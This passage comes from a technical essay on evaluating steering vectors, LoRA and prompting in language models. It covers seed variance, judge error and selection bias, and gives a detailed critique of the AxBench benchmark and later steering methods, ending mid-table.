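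The simplest remedy is to average each method's outputs within a concept, subtract one method's average from the other's, and test the differences across concepts. This treats the concepts as the sample, which suits a claim about how a method will do on untested concepts. An operator who cares about one behaviour can instead treat the items for that behaviour as the sample. Several responses to the same question also form a cluster, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for these calculations, covers that case too.

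In the long conversations of Xenos and colleagues, steering led the system prompt by nine points. That lead is based on 90 replies, but they came from only 30 conversations on five concepts, so they are clustered and provide weaker evidence than 90 independent replies would.

### The judge

Adding test items does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used three LLM judges to rate the safety of 141 responses. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated score. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the wording of their instructions. In the applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.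 Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

These figures are for a single score, and judge error affects comparisons between methods less. If one judge scores every response, its strictness raises or lowers all methods' scores together and mostly cancels out of the gap. A bias towards one method's style remains, however. For example, a judge that rewards every mention of the target topic would favour a vector that makes the model repeat it. Rescoring a sample of the outputs with a judge from another developer is an easy check for this bias, and human ratings are a better one. Xenos and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct as their judge on the AxBench topics, then had 23 people rate 296 outputs. The human ratings put the methods in the same order, so the ranking is unlikely to be a quirk of that judge.

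### How much a seed can change

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, finetuned BERT, an early language model, 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks, changing only the random seeds. They varied the last layer's initial weights and the data order separately, and the two contributed about equally to the spread in scores. On RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, the standard deviation was 6.9 points, partly because some runs failed outright. On a sentiment task with 67,000 examples, it was 0.3 points.

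*Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extended this to LoRA and three other methods that train few parameters. LoRA averaged 69.7 on RTE over 20 seeds, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points, while full finetuning averaged 73.8 with a standard deviation of 3.2. On the four tasks with more than 10,000 examples, LoRA's standard deviation never exceeded 0.7. Chen and colleagues attributed the difference to the number of training steps rather than the number of examples. The spread grew early in training and shrank later, so steering experiments that train a LoRA for under 100 steps may well stop while the spread is still large.

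Evidence on how rank affects LoRA's stability is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that LoRA became less stable as its rank rose from 8 to 32. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026), which trained a 60-million-parameter model to write database queries, found the largest spread at rank 2. The three rank-2 runs scored 38.6%, 27.8% and 27.6%, while full finetuning stayed between 69.8% and 71.2%. Chen and colleagues did not test ranks below 8, and the rank-2 runs, which scored about 40 points below full finetuning on average, had probably not finished learning. The size of the spread is also uncertain with only three runs.

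Scores can also vary widely between seeds in larger models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) finetuned models with 21 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes. They then retrained one LoRA configuration with three seeds and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every difference they had been trying to explain. They interpreted the result as an occasional failure, in which perhaps one run in three scores about eight points low. Reporting only the average would hide such a failure, so papers should list the score of every run.

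| Experiment | Runs | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, full finetuning, RTE (Dodge and colleagues) | 625 | 6.9 |
| RoBERTa-base, LoRA, RTE (Chen and colleagues) | 20 | 7.9 |
| RoBERTa-base, LoRA, MNLI, a large GLUE task (Chen and colleagues) | 10 | 0.2 |
| 60-million-parameter model, rank-2 LoRA, database queries (*How Small Can You Go?*) | 3 | 6.3 |
| Rank-32 LoRA, Greek reasoning (Kirouane and Petrocheilos) | 3 | 4.4 |
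| Gemma-3-1B, LoRA, mathematics (Lee and colleagues) | 3 | about 0.8 |

The experimenter can't avoid the problem by finding a good seed. Dodge and colleagues found some initial weights that worked well on all four of their tasks, but *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds on a wider set of tasks and found no evidence that any of them, including the popular 42, was better overall.

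A result can also be statistically significant across test items but disappear with a new seed. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a contest entry trained with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen model. With seed 42, going from 2,000 to 2,348 training examples lowered the error score by 0.010, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.020 that accounted only for the choice of test items. When the team retrained with three new seeds at four training-set sizes, the average error stayed between 0.0397 and 0.0407.

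*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a comparison with enough seeds. It used up to 15 per condition to compare LoRA with full finetuning on sorting safe prompts from unsafe ones. Full finetuning led by two to three points at conventional learning rates, but the gap closed on the model where both methods' learning rates were searched in the same way. The paper also cites a simulation in which comparisons with one run per method showed a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three in four real ones.

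### Steering vectors: which examples, and which inputs

Before testing, a DiffMean vector varies mainly with the choice of examples. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed vectors for 36 behaviours in the chat version of Llama-2-7B from the average difference between paired answers. The vectors varied widely between draws of 5 to 30 examples but were nearly identical between draws of 200 to 500, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means the same direction). AxBench's 72 positive examples per concept fall between these ranges, so it is worth redrawing them a few times, which takes seconds. In *CircuitSteer*, vectors from two draws had similarities of 0.90 to 0.97.

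A stable vector can still fail on many inputs. Braun and colleagues measured how much each vector raised the score of the desired answer relative to the other answer, on 500 test questions per behaviour. The average effect was positive for all seven ways of writing the training prompts, but on about a third of the questions the vector pushed the model away from the desired answer. For individual behaviours, that share ranged from 3% to 50%. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a longer study of the same problem, reports an overall share between 29% and 43%, depending on the training prompts. Even for the six behaviours easiest to steer, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on 9.5% to 22.5% of the questions.

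Some of these shifts are surely too small to change the answer, and both studies used multiple-choice questions. But a user who turns on a vector to make a model more honest will care if it makes one reply in five less honest. A comparison should therefore report, next to the average, the share of items that each method made worse than the unmodified model. This should include the prompting baseline, since prompts can also make some items worse.

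### The best of 14

Selecting the highest of several noisy scores biases the result upward. Suppose a steering vector has the same true success rate, 50%, at all 14 steering factors, and the experimenter scores each factor on the same 100 test items. Each score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of 14 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so if the scores were independent, the best would average about 58.5%. Using the same items for every factor makes the scores correlated, and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the excess from 8.5 points to 6.

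Choosing a factor separately for each concept makes the bias much larger, because each choice depends on few items. Suppose each concept has 10 items, errors are independent, and all 14 factors have a true accuracy of 50%. The best-scoring factor then gets 7.6 items right on average instead of 5. Averaging over 500 concepts doesn't remove this bias, because it raises the expected score for every concept. Scoring the chosen factor on fresh items does remove it, which is why AxBench splits its instructions in half.

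Picking a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, has the same effect. Chen and colleagues split the RTE validation set in half and tested on one half. They compared picking the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the other half with picking the one with the best accuracy on the test half itself. Picking on the test half raised test accuracy from 79.3 to 79.6 for full finetuning, from 75.1 to 77.7 for LoRA, and from 57.8 to 67.2 for prefix-tuning. The gains differ widely, so using the same flawed procedure for every method does not make a comparison fair.

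Reporting the best seed is also a form of selection. Dodge and colleagues raised BERT's RTE score from published scores of about 70 to 77.3 by keeping the best of hundreds of runs, to show how misleading such comparisons are. A paper gives its own method a smaller advantage of the same kind if it reports the best of five runs for that method but copies a LoRA score from a single run.

Rerunning a chosen layer with more seeds doesn't remove the bias from choosing it. *Topological Steering* (2026), which derives a steering direction from the shape of a set of activations, first searched over layers and then reran the best one with five seeds. All five runs beat the DiffMean baseline, by 0.0075 to 0.0127. This is good evidence that the gain on that layer is repeatable. Measuring how much of the gain came from choosing the layer would require repeating the whole search with each seed, or scoring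 that layer on prompts not used in the search.

Cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test set, can also leak information from the test data into the choice of settings. Xenos and colleagues chose settings for each concept on three different splits of the evaluation prompts, then took a majority vote, so all the prompts influenced the winning setting. On the AxBench topics with Gemma-2-9B, their method scored 0.84 with every setting tuned per concept and 0.70 with two of the settings fixed in advance. Some of that difference is probably a real benefit of tuning, but separating it from luck would require testing on fresh prompts.

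### How many seeds and items

To detect a true gap δ four times out of five, using the conventional threshold of p below 0.05, a paired test needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² D/δ²

items, where D is the share of items on which exactly one method is right. This is a simplified form of Miller's formula, which gives 969 items for a three-point gap when D is one ninth. For seeds, the number of runs per method is about

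2((1.96 + 0.84)σ/δ)² + 1

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The extra run allows for having to estimate σ from the same runs. The table treats three seeds as the minimum, since two give almost no idea of the spread.

| Needed to detect a gap of | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items, paired, methods differ on 12% | 9,400 | 1,050 | 380 |
| Items, paired, methods differ on 25% | 19,600 | 2,200 | 790 |
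| Items, unpaired, scores near 50% | 39,200 | 4,400 | 1,600 |
| Seeds per method, spread of 0.8 points | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Seeds per method, spread of 2 points | 64 | 8 | 4 |
| Seeds per method, spread of 4.4 points | 305 | 35 | 14 |

Each row ignores the other source of noise, so a real experiment needs more seeds and more test items than the rows suggest. With three seeds per method, a spread of 2 points, and the 277 RTE items from the earlier example, a comparison would reliably detect only gaps of roughly 7 points or more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, which was more than they could run.

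A claim that two methods perform equally well needs its own test, because failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none. Alderete and colleagues fixed a margin before their runs and required the 90% interval for the gap to lie entirely inside it. If the methods really are equal, passing this test takes about 9% more items than detecting a gap the size of the margin. With 277 items and methods that disagree on 12% of them, the margin would have to be about six points to give an 80% chance of passing.

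## AxBench: prompting, finetuning and steering on one test

AxBench (Wu et al., ICML 2025) runs twelve methods through the same steering test, including prompting, LoRA, LoReFT and full finetuning. Prompting steered best, followed by finetuning. Wu et al. trained every baseline themselves and chose steering factors on separate instructions, so the ranking does not depend on copied scores or on picking the best result from the test set. The comparison still has weaknesses, some of which lower the finetuning scores and others the steering scores.

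### From a list of concepts to a score

The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE features with short machine-written descriptions. AxBench uses the features of GemmaScope, a collection of SAEs that Google trained on its Gemma models. The descriptions range from rental services and their equipment to the syntax of C++ and the nature and condition of entities. The test then has five steps:

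1. Wu and colleagues drew 500 concepts for each of four settings: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Both models are instruction-tuned, with about two and nine billion weights.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned each concept to text, code or mathematics. It then answered 72 instructions of that kind, working the concept into every answer. The Gemma model under test answered other instructions in its usual way, which gave 72 negative examples.
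3. For each concept, they trained or computed one intervention per method, or had a language model write a prompt.
4. They drew 10 instructions per concept from AlpacaEval and generated up to 128 tokens for each, at 14 steering factors between 0.2 and 5.
5. An LLM judge rated the responses. The factor that did best on five of the instructions set the strength for the other five, which gave the reported score.

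Prompting and finetuning have no steering factor, so each produced one response per test instruction. A steering method needed 70,000 responses in each setting, of which 2,500 counted towards its final score. The code released by Wu and colleagues has separate commands for choosing the factor and for final scoring. Generating new training data with it costs less than a cent per concept.

### One score worked by hand

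The judge gives each response separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept, how closely it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. Wu and colleagues first tried a single combined rating, but the judge usually ignored a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. They also had the judge explain each rating before giving it, which worked much better than asking for the number alone.

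The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of the ratings c, i and f:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f) = 3cif / (ci + cf + if)

In one of the paper's examples, Gemma-2-9B is prompted to explain natural selection while expressing positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. It compared natural selection to an artist chiselling a sculpture, then described birds with different beaks. The judge gave the response 1 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, (3 × 1 × 2 × 2) / (2 + 2 + 4) = 12/8 = 1.5.

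| Method and steering factor | Response | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Sculpture and birds' beaks | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| SAE feature, 4.0 | Natural selection as a successful event with attendees | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| ReFT-r1, 1.0 | A meadow full of colourful creatures | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| ReFT-r1, 0.2 | A playground analogy, then the start of an explanation | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
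| Supervised steering vector, 0.2 | Disconnected words | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If any of the three component scores is zero, the product cif is zero, and so is the overall score. An ordinary average would have given the playground response 1.0 even though it did not express the concept at all. The harmonic mean also prevents a method from scoring well by producing an unreadable jumble of concept words.

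A single response can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Since the lowest score above zero is 1, a method's average is also an upper limit on the fraction of its responses that scored above zero. SAE features averaged 0.165, so at most 16.5% of their responses had no zero among the three ratings. Most of the differences between weak methods therefore come from how often their responses scored zero.

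Another example shows why judged outputs are worth reading. At a factor of 1.2, ReFT-r1 produced a cheerful passage about picnics and music that never mentioned natural selection. The paper describes the passage as fluent but irrelevant, yet lists a concept rating of 0 and a relevance rating of 2. All three of its ratings match those for the playground response. The most likely explanation is a copying mistake in the appendix, but if the judge did give those ratings, both were badly wrong.

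None of the three ratings measures accuracy. The judge's instructions for rating relevance are to consider only the topic and ignore how informative the response is, so a false explanation of natural selection could still receive full marks.

### Prompting wins on the larger model

The last column below gives the percentage of concepts on which each method scored higher than the SAE feature, with ties counted as half a win.

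| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average | Wins against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full finetuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
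| DiffMean | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 50.0% |

On the smaller model, prompting and LoReFT tied at about 0.71. Prompting led only on the larger model, where it averaged 1.07 and LoReFT averaged 0.77, probably because the larger model follows instructions better. Steering did not improve on the larger model. DiffMean stayed at 0.24, and ReFT-r1 fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Two models from one family are not enough to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect steering to catch up on larger models.

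Prompting does not act at a particular layer, so its two scores on the same model differ only because of the concepts used and chance. The differences are small, 0.033 on the 2B model and 0.003 on the 9B model, which suggests that the sets of 500 concepts are about equally hard and that we can compare a method's scores at different layers.

AxBench does not give margins of error for these scores, but we can estimate them. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, and scores for the same concept have a correlation of 0.5, then 2,500 responses give a margin of about ±0.05, which is small enough to distinguish most rows of the table. But Wu and colleagues had the resources to test full finetuning on only the first 20 concepts. With 100 responses per setting, the margin is about ±0.24, which is too large to tell whether full finetuning is better or worse than LoRA.

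In its published abstract, AxBench describes ReFT-r1 as competitive at steering. This is fair for layer 10 of the smaller model, where ReFT-r1 came within 0.065 of prompting. In the other three settings it trailed prompting by 0.22 to 0.67, and it beat LoRA only at layer 20 of the larger model. ReFT-r1 did better against DiffMean, scoring more than twice as high even though both methods steer by adding one vector of the same size at the same layer. Most of DiffMean's weakness must therefore come from how it finds its direction, not from the limits of adding a single vector.

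In the earlier layers, raising the steering factor first increased the concept rating and then lowered it, while in the later layers the rating mostly kept rising. At any given level of relevance, ReFT-r1 still had the highest concept rating of the steering methods.

The win rates in the table are averages over the four settings. The paper's text gives different figures, 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for DiffMean. The 88.0% can't be an average of the published results, because ReFT-r1's highest win rate in any setting was 85.2%. The averages in the table match the results for the individual settings, so they are the ones to cite.

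DiffMean scored 45% higher than SAE features on average but won on only 59% of concepts. Each concept has five test responses, and fewer than one in five SAE responses scored above zero, so the two methods probably tied at zero on many concepts.

### Detecting a concept is a different skill

AxBench also tests whether a method can detect a concept in a passage. It measures this with AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the concept gets a higher score than a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

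| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

A linear probe is a classifier that learns one direction to separate tokens in positive examples from tokens in negative ones. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference in detection performance among the probe, DiffMean and ReFT-r1. For detection, "prompting" meant asking the LLM judge to rate each passage 0, 1 or 2. Many passages therefore tie, which limits the AUROC prompting can reach.

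The simple methods' advantage over prompting grew when the concept was rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative passages, so that only about 1% of passages contained the concept, and measured F1. This is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged passages that contain the concept) and recall (the share of passages containing the concept that are flagged). At layer 10 of the smaller model, DiffMean's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71, while prompting's fell from 0.85 to 0.44. Anyone monitoring a model for something unusual faces this imbalance, and a dot product with a stored vector also takes far less computation than asking another model to read every passage.

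The task may be easier than it looks, though. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, which Wu and colleagues attribute to statistical biases in machine-written text. One such bias probably arises because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples and Gemma wrote the negatives, so a method could separate them partly by recognising which model wrote each one. The test set includes some harder negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used related words in a different sense. These reduce the problem in the test but not in training, where Wu and colleagues left them out.

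The same bias could weaken DiffMean as a steering method. Its vector is the average difference between the positive and negative examples, so it contains the difference between the two writers as well as the concept. It can also contain a difference in subject matter, since the positives all come from the concept's own genre and the negatives come from all three. Adding the vector to Gemma's activations would push the model towards all of these. An experimenter could test this by having Gemma write both sets, with a prompt requesting the concept for the positives.

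### The LoRA baseline is probably too weak

LoRA's average score fell from 0.64 on the smaller model to 0.59 on the larger one, which is a warning sign for a finetuning baseline. LoReFT, trained on the same positive examples, rose from 0.71 to 0.77, so the training data alone do not explain LoRA's decline.

The placement of LoRA's adapters may explain part of this result. Wu and colleagues put them only on the attention output matrix, which combines the results of a layer's attention and writes them back into the hidden representation. This is a form of attention-only placement, which did worse in Thinking Machines' experiments.

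Wu and colleagues list four layers for LoRA: 5, 10, 15 and 20 in the smaller model, and 12, 20, 31 and 39 in the larger. In their tables, they do not give the rank or specify whether LoRA adapted the four layers together or one at a time. Even if LoRA adapted all four together, it changed only 4 of the 182 weight matrices in the smaller model's layers and 4 of the 294 in the larger model's. At the same rank, adapting all 182 matrices in the smaller model would take about 75 times as many parameters.

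The learning-rate search was narrow as well. The table shows the values tried on Gemma-2-2B.

| Setting | LoRA and LoReFT | Full finetuning | ReFT-r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 3e-4, 6e-4, 9e-4, 1e-3 | 1e-5, 2e-5, 4e-5 | 1e-3, 5e-3, 1e-2, 2e-2 |
| Batch size | 18, 36 | 36, 72, 144 | 3, 6, 12 |
| Passes over the data | 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 | 8, 12, 24, 48 | 3, 6, 12, 24 |
| Settings chosen by | Steering score | Steering score | Detection score |

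LoRA's highest learning rate was only 3.3 times its lowest, while ReFT-r1's was 20 times its lowest. On the larger model, Wu and colleagues added 5e-3 for LoRA but nothing below 3e-4. LoRA's best rates in the sweeps by Lee and colleagues mostly fell in or near this range, so it is a sensible place to start. But those sweeps used adapters on every linear layer and trained for much longer. With 72 examples, LoRA gets six updates from three passes at a batch size of 36, and only 192 from 48 passes at a batch size of 18. Runs this short often need a higher learning rate.

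Wu and colleagues also tuned the steering factor, which sets the strength of each steering vector, separately for each concept, but fixed LoRA's α at 32. The same 14-value search is possible for LoRA, because an experimenter can multiply a finished LoRA correction by any number before adding it to the weights. The search would let the experimenter weaken an adapter that had damaged fluency, or strengthen one that barely expressed the concept.

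Finetuning used only the 72 positive examples and discarded the negatives. This probably did little harm with ordinary supervised training, because every test response is supposed to contain the concept. The quality of the positives may matter more. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to prioritize the concept, even if the response's overall meaning was not fully coherent, and a finetuned model learns to imitate any awkward responses that resulted. Scoring the training responses with the same judge would show, without any training, roughly how well a model could do by imitating them. If they scored only about 0.8, better tuning could not bring LoRA close to prompting on the larger model.

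If a stronger LoRA only matched LoReFT, prompting would still lead by 0.3 on the larger model, but ReFT-r1 would no longer appear close to LoRA. LoRA would have to gain 0.48 to match prompting on that model. AxBench did not test LoRA on the feed-forward matrices, so it does not rule out such a gain. This uncertainty also affects later papers that use AxBench's LoRA score as their target, because matching that score shows only that a method is as good as LoRA with this placement and this search.

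### Tuning for detection and testing on steering

The search for training settings was also unfair to some of the steering methods. Wu and colleagues tuned each trained method on ten concepts. ReFT-r1, the linear probe and the supervised steering vector can also detect concepts, so to save computing time, Wu and colleagues chose their settings by detection AUROC. LoRA, LoReFT and full finetuning can't detect concepts, so Wu and colleagues chose their settings by steering score. DiffMean has no training settings.

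A method's detection score is a poor guide to its steering score. In the clearest case, the supervised steering vector at layer 20 of the smaller model had a detection AUROC of 0.950 and a steering score of 0.001. The probe had nearly the best detection average and one of the worst steering averages. Choosing settings by detection therefore puts ReFT-r1 at a disadvantage, although the published scores are not enough to determine its size. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that using one constant steering factor during tuning may have understated steering performance overall.

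The supervised steering vector had a second disadvantage. During training, Wu and colleagues added the vector w to the activations unscaled (α = 1). At test time, α was the largest value of h · w found in a set of passages, multiplied by one of the 14 factors. That range of α includes 1 only if the largest value is between 0.2 and 5. The paper's example of disconnected words came from a factor of 0.2, the lowest, so the right strength for that vector may have been lower than any they tried.

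The other learned vectors avoid this mismatch in scale because Wu and colleagues fixed their length at one. They did not do this for the supervised vector because they found it made the vector hard to use. The supervised vector's average of 0.026 is therefore weak evidence against learning a vector by gradient descent. Anyone repeating the test should include α = 1 and several smaller values, and choose the training settings by steering score.

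AxBench also restricted single-vector methods to the layers chosen for the SAEs. ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 at the earlier layer of each model, but only 0.51 and 0.40 at the later ones, so a user free to pick the layer would choose the earlier one or try others. The earlier-layer score is slightly above LoRA's overall average of 0.615, but it is still 0.44 below prompting on the larger model. The choice between these two layers therefore does not change the main result.

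### GPT-4o-mini as writer and judge

GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples. Wu and colleagues describe the prompt writer and the judge only as language models. Both were probably GPT-4o-mini too, since the released code uses an OpenAI key, though that key would also work with other OpenAI models.

Using one model in all three roles can raise scores in two ways. First, language models acting as judges may prefer text that resembles their own. This would help LoRA, LoReFT and full finetuning most, because they train the model to reproduce GPT-4o-mini's responses word by word. A prompted Gemma model still writes in its own style, so this bias would make prompting's lead look smaller than it is.

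The second bias comes from how GPT-4o-mini interprets concept descriptions. A description such as "statements about the nature and condition of entities" is vague, and GPT-4o-mini will probably interpret it the same way when judging responses as when writing the examples and the prompt. This helps prompting and every method trained on those examples, but not an SAE feature chosen by its description, because the feature existed before GPT-4o-mini interpreted the description. Rescoring some of the responses with a judge model from another developer would help to show how much either bias matters.

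Prompting had a disadvantage too. Each concept got one machine-written prompt, with no examples and no choice among drafts, while each steering vector was tried at 14 strengths. But the prompt closely described the test. In the published example, it told Gemma to bring in the concept even if it seemed unrelated to the question, which the judge rewards. The trained methods had to learn this from examples. For about three in ten concepts, those examples were answers to code or mathematics instructions, while the test instructions came from AlpacaEval, which covers general requests. A method that learned to add C++ syntax to answers about programming may not add it to an answer about evolution.

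### Why the SAE scores are hard to interpret

An SAE feature can steer badly because the dictionary contains no good direction for the concept, the experimenter picked the wrong feature, or the feature's description is wrong. AxBench does not fully separate these causes. Wu and colleagues say that Neuronpedia's descriptions lean towards individual words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the poor SAE results.

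To make the comparison fairer, AxBench included a second SAE condition that used the labelled examples, instead of the description, to find the feature that best separated positive from negative passages. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering fell from 0.165 to 0.157, so using the labels to choose features by detection did not help steering. A feature that is active when a concept appears does not necessarily make the model write about it, and some of the chosen features may have responded to GPT-4o-mini's style.

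For Gemma-2-2B, AxBench also used SAEs trained on the base model, because none existed for the instruction-tuned version. This mismatch probably isn't the main problem, since GemmaScope includes SAEs for the instruction-tuned 9B model and SAE steering scored about the same on both models.

How the experimenter selects features matters more. In a later entry on the project's leaderboard, filtered SAE features scored 0.546 and 0.470 on the larger model, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original test. AxBench is thus good evidence against picking a feature by its description and expecting it to steer, but it doesn't measure the best that SAE features can do.

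### From inserted topics to changed behaviour

AxBench shows fairly clearly that a single machine-written prompt is better than any of the steering or finetuning methods, as Wu and colleagues ran them, at getting Gemma-2-9B to work a described topic into short answers to unrelated questions. The gap between prompting and the best steering method is too large to be chance, and the result is more convincing because the prompting was not tuned. On Gemma-2-2B, prompting and LoReFT look equally good on the available evidence.

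In AxBench, the concept usually has nothing to do with the instruction. A response might have to mention rental equipment while explaining natural selection, and steering strongly towards the concept can make the explanation worse. Many uses of steering in alignment research are different. Someone who wants a less sycophantic model wants it to answer the same question without deferring to the user, rather than add sentences about honesty. Steering might lose less there, because an honest answer can be entirely relevant.

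Prompting could also do worse on behaviour than on topics. A model that follows instructions can usually mention a topic when told to. But it may not detect when it is flattering someone, and it may refuse to show a trait that its developers trained it to avoid. In other papers, prompting beats steering on some tests of sycophancy and personality and loses on others.

AxBench also measures only whether a method can add a concept to a model's output. Safety work often aims to remove a behaviour, and testing this requires questions that normally elicit the behaviour and a judge that gives higher scores when it is absent. To adapt the benchmark to sycophancy, an experimenter would replace the AlpacaEval instructions with questions in which the user states an opinion, sometimes a correct one. The concept rating would instead measure whether the model gave its honest answer, and a fourth rating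 would measure whether that answer was true.

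## Steering methods after AxBench, held against prompting

In AxBench, steering vectors scored far below prompting on Gemma-2-9B, where ReFT-r1 averaged 0.52 and prompting 1.07. Several newer methods have narrowed this gap. Two score slightly above prompting at one layer of Gemma-2-9B, and a third beats it only on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. However, the prompt they beat is nearly always AxBench's single untuned one, and later papers mostly copy its scores while tuning their own methods much more.

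### SAE features chosen by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench picked the wrong features. To find features that change what the model writes, they pass each feature's decoder direction through the model's final layer, a technique called the logit lens, which gives the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. They then run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," while strongly amplifying the feature, and look at whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. With rank r, probability p and a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

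(1 − r/V)p

and subtract the value without the intervention. The result is the feature's output score. It takes one pass through the model and needs no examples of the concept.

For a token near the top of the ranking, r/V is almost zero, so the score is roughly the token's probability. A layer-22 feature in Gemma-2-2B that promotes "hair" scores 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength turned a sentence about a woman in the distance into one about a girl with messy hair. A layer-8 feature that detects the word "primary" scores almost zero, and steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school".

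Arad and colleagues repeated AxBench's SAE test on Gemma-2-9B and dropped features with low output scores. They copied the LoRA and prompting scores from AxBench.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, AxBench's run | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, new run, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
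| LoRA, copied | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, copied | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper describes the improvement as nearly threefold, but that figure includes the difference between the two unfiltered runs. At layer 31, rerunning the test accounts for three quarters of the gain and filtering for one quarter. Arad and colleagues suggest the new run scored higher because it used different instructions or the LLM judge was unstable. Either could have changed the LoRA and prompting scores too, so those baselines need to be rerun under the new conditions.

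The filtered averages also appear to cover fewer concepts than the baselines. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so dropping the feature drops the concept. If the filtered and unfiltered averages use the same responses, at most 54% of the concepts at layer 20 survived the strictest filter, since the dropped concepts can't have scored below zero. Counting the dropped concepts as failures would bring the average back to 0.293 or less. A fair comparison would score LoRA and prompting on only the surviving concepts, or search for a replacement whenever the filter rejects a feature.

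Output scores are still useful because they let someone with a finished dictionary discard features that are unlikely to steer before spending time on them. The comparison with LoRA is much weaker evidence. The paper's claim that SAE features reached 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20 is consistent with treating LoRA's 0.602 as the best score, but ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 there and LoReFT 0.777. Choosing features remains an open problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best choice either. Features that point in a similar direction to a trained probe tend to steer about equally well, perhaps because the dictionary has split one concept among them.

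### Training a vector on preferences

Most learned steering methods in AxBench train the model to reproduce a response that contains the concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, instead train on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept (y′) and one without it (y). Their method is called RePS, for reference-free preference steering. With the intervention switched on, training increases

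Δ = β log p(y′)/|y′| − log p(y)/|y|

where p is the probability that the steered model gives to a response and |y| is its length in tokens. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unmodified model considers y′ unlikely. A second term trains the opposite case: with the intervention reversed, y should become the more probable response. For a steering vector, reversing means removing whatever part of the activation points along the vector.

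An earlier preference method, BiPO, measured both probabilities relative to the unmodified model, which discourages large changes. Steering towards an unrelated topic requires large changes, and BiPO's vectors scored only 0.17 to 0.22 on the two Gemma-2 models.

Wu, Yu and colleagues used 72 pairs per concept and tested vectors, LoRA and LoReFT with both kinds of training. They tuned each combination with the same number of runs, 72 on the Gemma-2 models and 168 on the Gemma-3 models. The prompting scores for Gemma-2 match AxBench's to three decimal places. For Gemma-3, a language model wrote new system prompts, some of which may include examples.

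| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3 12B | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
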